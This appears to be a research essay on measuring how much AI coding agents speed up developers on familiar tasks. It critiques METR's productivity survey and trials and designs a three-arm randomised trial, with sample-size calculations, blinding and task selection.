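Suppose such a researcher works for eight hours with an agent. She spends six hours on her usual work, which would have taken nine without AI, and two on a dashboard that would have taken 15. She has done 24 hours' worth of tasks in eight, so she is three times as fast. But without AI, she would never have spent 15 hours on the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth as much to her as two hours of her usual unaided work, she has produced 11 hours' worth of value in eight, or about 1.4 times as much. On her usual work alone, she is 1.5 times as fast.

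The survey doesn't measure that last figure, which is the relevant one for familiar tasks. A developer could truthfully report a threefold gain and still fix familiar bugs no faster than before, if AI saved enough time on other work.

Even the lower estimates depend on who answered. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. A low response rate distorts the average most when people's willingness to reply depends on what they would report. For example, if half of the people on a mailing list would report a threefold gain and the other half no gain, the true average is 2 times. If 3% of the first half and 1% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 2% and the average reply is 2.5 times. The average could also be too low, since people who are busy with their agents may ignore surveys. METR paid about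 70% of participants, which may have brought in some people with no strong opinion.

Respondents may also misjudge their own gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. Both results could be true, because the survey covered different people and tasks and asked about value rather than speed, but the contrast is a reason to treat the later figures with caution.

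METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that these employees are better calibrated because they know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects. They might instead be overcorrecting for that gap, or their work might suit AI less well.

The respondents' answers were fairly consistent with one another. The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR estimated the salaries with a language model and regards this result as weak evidence. METR then examined the seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. It could inspect public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. For another of the seven, it thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work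 but suspected that this had increased the quantity of the person's output more than its value.

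## How to test the question directly

Nobody seems to have compared a developer alone, the same developer with an agent, and an agent alone on familiar tasks from the developer's own project. The nearest precedent is *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested mid-2025 models. Each of 45 participants attempted two programming tasks by hand and two with GitHub Copilot's agent, and the researchers also ran agents alone on tasks built from the same templates. Participants solved 19% of the tasks by hand and 31% with the agent, while the best agent alone solved under 1%.

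That last figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because Luo and colleagues kept a template only if leading models failed on it at least 90% of the time. The participants were students and recent graduates, and none was working on their own project. But a similar three-way comparison would work for maintainers.

### Three arms

The study could run as follows.

1. Developers list tasks from their own projects that they would do soon anyway, and describe what a finished result must include.
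2. For each task, they forecast the time by hand, rate their prior exposure from 1 to 5, and write down how they intend to do it.
3. A random draw assigns the task to one of three arms: developer alone, developer with agent, or agent alone.
4. Reviewers who don't know the arm decide whether they would accept the result.
5. If they reject it, the developer corrects it or starts again, and keeps recording time until they accept it.

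Before assignment, Becker and colleagues already collected forecasts, as well as exposure ratings for about half of the tasks. The written approach, the agent-alone arm and the blind review would be new.

In the agent-alone arm, the agent should get the task description but not the developer's approach, because the approach would give it the benefit of her intuition. Researchers could also run the agent on copies of the tasks assigned to people, once with the approach and once without. Comparing the two runs would show how much of a developer's knowledge fits into a few lines of instructions, though it would require some computing and more reviewing.

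Developers would record their working time and the elapsed time separately for each task. Elapsed time runs from the start of work until the change is accepted, excluding the wait for a reviewer. Reviewers should record their time too.

Developers will always know whether they are using an agent, so their expectations may affect how they work. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance, and some suggested keeping at least the assessors blind. For code, that means removing any line that names the model and rewriting descriptions in a standard form, since long descriptions might reveal that an agent was used. To check the blinding, reviewers could also guess the arm for each change. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the blinding has failed. Two reviewers per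 change would help with the inconsistency that METR found among maintainers.

### What a written approach adds

A developer who gives a rating of 5 feels sure of her approach but may be wrong. Reviewers can check by comparing the approach she wrote down with the solution that worked. For example, she might write that dates come out a day early because the export function ignores time zones, and that she would convert them there. Reviewers can later see whether the bug was in that function and whether converting the dates fixed it.

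An agent might save a developer little time when her planned approach is right and a lot when it is wrong, or it might follow her mistake and save nothing. An average over all the tasks she rated 5 would hide these differences.

Reviewers should judge whether the developer's plan would have worked, using the final solution as evidence and without knowing which arm the task was in. The final solution may differ from a sound plan because of the agent. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, 51% of participants reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed. If a developer plans to fix a bug in one place and the agent fixes it in another, her plan may have been just as good. Counting only plans that match the final solution would make developers' intuition look worse in the arms with an agent, so the "sound intuition" tasks would no longer be comparable across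 arms, despite random assignment.

Writing a plan can also change the work, because describing a problem sometimes reveals the answer. Developers should write one for every task, whichever arm the task is assigned to, and a two-minute limit would keep the effect small. If a developer pastes her plan into the agent's instructions, the time spent writing it counts as working time. Some experts can't put what they know into words, so a blank or vague plan doesn't prove that a developer has no intuition. The rating is therefore still useful alongside the plan.

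### How many tasks

Completion times vary so much that the study has to be large. With two arms of equal size, the standard error of the estimated effect on log time is

SE = 2σ/√N

N is the number of tasks in both arms together. σ is the residual standard deviation, the typical variation in log time that remains after adjusting for the forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ with a 5% significance test, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

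N = (2.8 × 2σ/δ)²

A 20% time saving is a δ of ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If σ is 0.7, the study needs about 310 tasks. The 0.7 is illustrative but probably close, since the interval Becker and colleagues reported for 246 tasks implies a σ of about 0.62. With that σ, the study would need about 240 tasks.

Finding out whether the effect differs between familiar and unfamiliar tasks takes many more. Researchers have to estimate the effect separately for each half of the tasks and subtract one estimate from the other. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that this doubles the standard error:

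SE = 4σ/√N, so N = (2.8 × 4σ/δ)²

Here δ is the difference between the two effects in log time. Doubling the standard error quadruples the number of tasks needed, and halving δ quadruples it again.

| What the study should detect | Example | Tasks, two arms | Tasks, three arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% time saving | 80 minutes instead of 100 | 310 | 465 |
| An equally large difference by familiarity | 20% saved on unfamiliar tasks, none on familiar ones | 1,240 | 1,860 |
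| A difference half as large | 20% saved on unfamiliar tasks, 11% on familiar ones | 4,900 | 7,400 |

The three-arm figures allow the same precision when comparing any two arms. For the study in the middle row, the two arms with a developer would cost about $370,000, excluding reviewers' pay. This assumes a rate of $150 an hour and two hours per task, the average in METR's first trial.

The top row is enough to test whether agents save time on familiar tasks, if every task in the study is familiar. The larger numbers are needed only to test whether familiarity changes the effect, so it would make sense to run the smaller study first.

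The smaller study should not also compare familiar with unfamiliar tasks. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When such a difference reaches statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

Real differences may be smaller still. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated savings of 12% and 5% from METR's second trial. Detecting a gap that small would take about 10,500 tasks in two arms.

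Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, which raises the 2.8 to about 3.65 and the 310 tasks to about 525. Comparing quality also requires a large sample, with about 200 tasks in each arm needed to distinguish a 90% acceptance rate from an 80% one.

#### Several tasks from each developer

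These formulas treat tasks as independent, but 20 tasks from one developer are less informative about developers in general than one task from each of 20. If each developer does tasks in both arms, her general speed cancels out. What remains is that agents help some developers more than others. With J developers, the squared standard error becomes

SE² = 4σ²/N + τ²/J

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between developers. Suppose τ is 0.2, which is also illustrative and means that about two thirds of developers are within roughly 20% of the average effect. With 20 tasks each, detecting a 20% saving would take 22 developers and 440 tasks. With 50 tasks each, it would take 13 developers and 650 tasks. Recruiting more people is therefore better than getting more tasks from the same ones.

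TFD fitted a model of this kind to METR's data, with a separate baseline and AI effect for each developer. To measure how the AI effect varies with familiarity, a study should include both familiar and unfamiliar tasks from each developer, so that it doesn't compare one maintainer with another.

### Developers who won't work by hand

Some developers refused to take part in METR's second trial or withheld tasks from it, which made its results hard to interpret. Withholding seems to have begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in that trial recalls not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on tasks that felt important or daunting.

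Better pay would help, and researchers could also assign fewer tasks to the unaided arm. Assigning one task in five to that arm, instead of half, would raise the total needed for a two-arm comparison from about 310 tasks to 480, but would cut the number developers do by hand from 155 to 97.

To see which tasks developers withhold, researchers could ask them to list everything they plan to do in the next two weeks, then draw tasks from that list at random. Developers could still refuse a task, but the researchers would already have its forecast and exposure rating and could check whether refused tasks differ from the rest.

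Some developers will agree to work by hand and then use AI anyway. Becker and colleagues found AI use in three of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and at least one case looked accidental. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring participants, blocking AI sites, and letting participants admit after the study that they broke the rules without losing pay. Researchers also have to define "by hand", because search engines and editors now have AI built in. The most relevant comparison is probably with a developer who has her usual editor, search and documentation but no generated code or answers.

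### Skill with agents and lost practice

An agent may save time for someone who has used agents daily for a year and waste it for someone who started last week. Since every developer works in both human arms, differences in skill can't create a false effect, but they do influence the size of the measured effect. Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies, including training everyone, screening for proficiency, and balancing the arms by experience. A short exercise with an agent, the same for everyone and scored before the trial begins, would be a better measure of skill than hours of use, which is crude. Testing whether skill changes the effect has the same sample-size problem as testing whether familiarity does.

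Developers may also lose skill at coding by hand, which would affect the comparison. To check for this, participants could do a few warm-up tasks without AI before the study starts. If their times fall relative to their forecasts over those tasks, they were out of practice. The study could also include developers who still write most of their code by hand. If agents save these developers much less time, lost practice may explain part of the benefit for the other participants, though people who avoid agents may differ in other ways.

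### Choosing the tasks

The solution to an old public issue may be in an agent's training data, or the agent may find it online. Unsolved tasks avoid most of this problem, and private projects reduce it further. If researchers run an agent on a copy of a task that a developer is also doing, they should finish the run before the developer's fix becomes public, or cut off the agent's internet access.

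Developers also need to leave out tasks that only AI makes worth doing. Before assignment, they could say whether they would do the task within a month if they had to do it by hand. This would usually rule out a dashboard that takes 15 hours by hand, but not a familiar bug fix. Similarly, the description of a finished result should exclude extra work within a task that the developer would do only with AI. One participant in METR's first trial, for example, admitted that without AI he would probably not have put so much work into getting some Python tooling right.

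Finally, handing one task to an agent can slow a developer down on a later, related task. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of randomisation to account for such interference. Here, that means assigning each group of closely related tasks to one arm, although the group then counts for little more than one independent task.

### Models that change during the study

At their recent pace of growth, agents' time horizons would more than triple during a six-month study. The tools can also change without notice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model start refusing more requests under the same name.

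The usual advice is to agree on a fixed model version with the provider. Where that isn't possible, researchers can run the same few test tasks every week to detect changes. If the model improves halfway through, random assignment still gives a fair comparison as long as all arms run throughout, but the result is an average over two versions of the model.

If the study fixes the agent's version, that version will be out of date by the time the results appear, but the developers' unaided times will remain useful for longer. Researchers can run a new agent on saved copies of the projects within days, though they would have to keep the solutions private so that later models can't train on them. Only the arm in which developers work with an agent needs new participants for each new model.

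### METR's alternatives

When METR judged its second trial unreliable in February 2026, it listed six other ways to study productivity: short intensive experiments, records of everyday work, questionnaires, fixed tasks, evaluations of agents alone, and experiments that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Records and questionnaires can't measure how long the same tasks take by hand, and agent evaluations measure only the agent working alone. Short experiments, fixed tasks, and experiments that assign each developer could answer the question with some changes.

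Short, intensive experiments are the best way to test familiar tasks. A developer who would refuse to work without AI on half her tasks for several months might agree to it for two well-paid days, and the model is unlikely to change in that time. If familiar tasks take 40 minutes on average, she could do about 20 in two days, so 22 developers could provide the 440 tasks calculated above. The main weakness is that two days is too short for long, repetitive familiar jobs, where agents may help most.

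If all developers are assigned the same tasks, they can't withhold work, and differences in task difficulty no longer add noise. But a task suitable for 50 strangers won't be in their own codebases, which removes most of what makes a task familiar. One solution is to recruit several people who maintain the same project, perhaps a team within a company, and have each of them do the same new issues on separate copies of the code. Few projects have enough maintainers for a large study, and the company would pay for the same fix several times.

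Fixed tasks would let researchers randomise familiarity, which METR's trials could not do. Researchers could teach half of the participants one type of task and half another, then test everyone on both. Any difference in the agent's benefit between familiar and unfamiliar tasks would then come from familiarity, not from the kind of person or project that tends to have familiar tasks. But a few hours of practice is a poor substitute for five years on a project, so this would test knowledge of a type of task better than knowledge of a codebase.

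Assigning whole developers to one condition stops them from choosing tasks to suit the coin flip. METR warns that it makes refusal by developers worse and reduces statistical power. The loss of power arises because a developer's general speed no longer cancels out. If m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the correlation between one developer's tasks after adjusting for forecasts, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of

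1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 tasks per developer and a ρ of 0.1, the study needs about 900 tasks from 45 developers, instead of 310 tasks. ρ may be lower than that, since Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little of the variation in time once they accounted for forecasts. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is less affected, because each developer does both kinds and her general speed cancels out. But a developer who refuses to work without AI half of the time is unlikely to accept a design that might take it away entirely.
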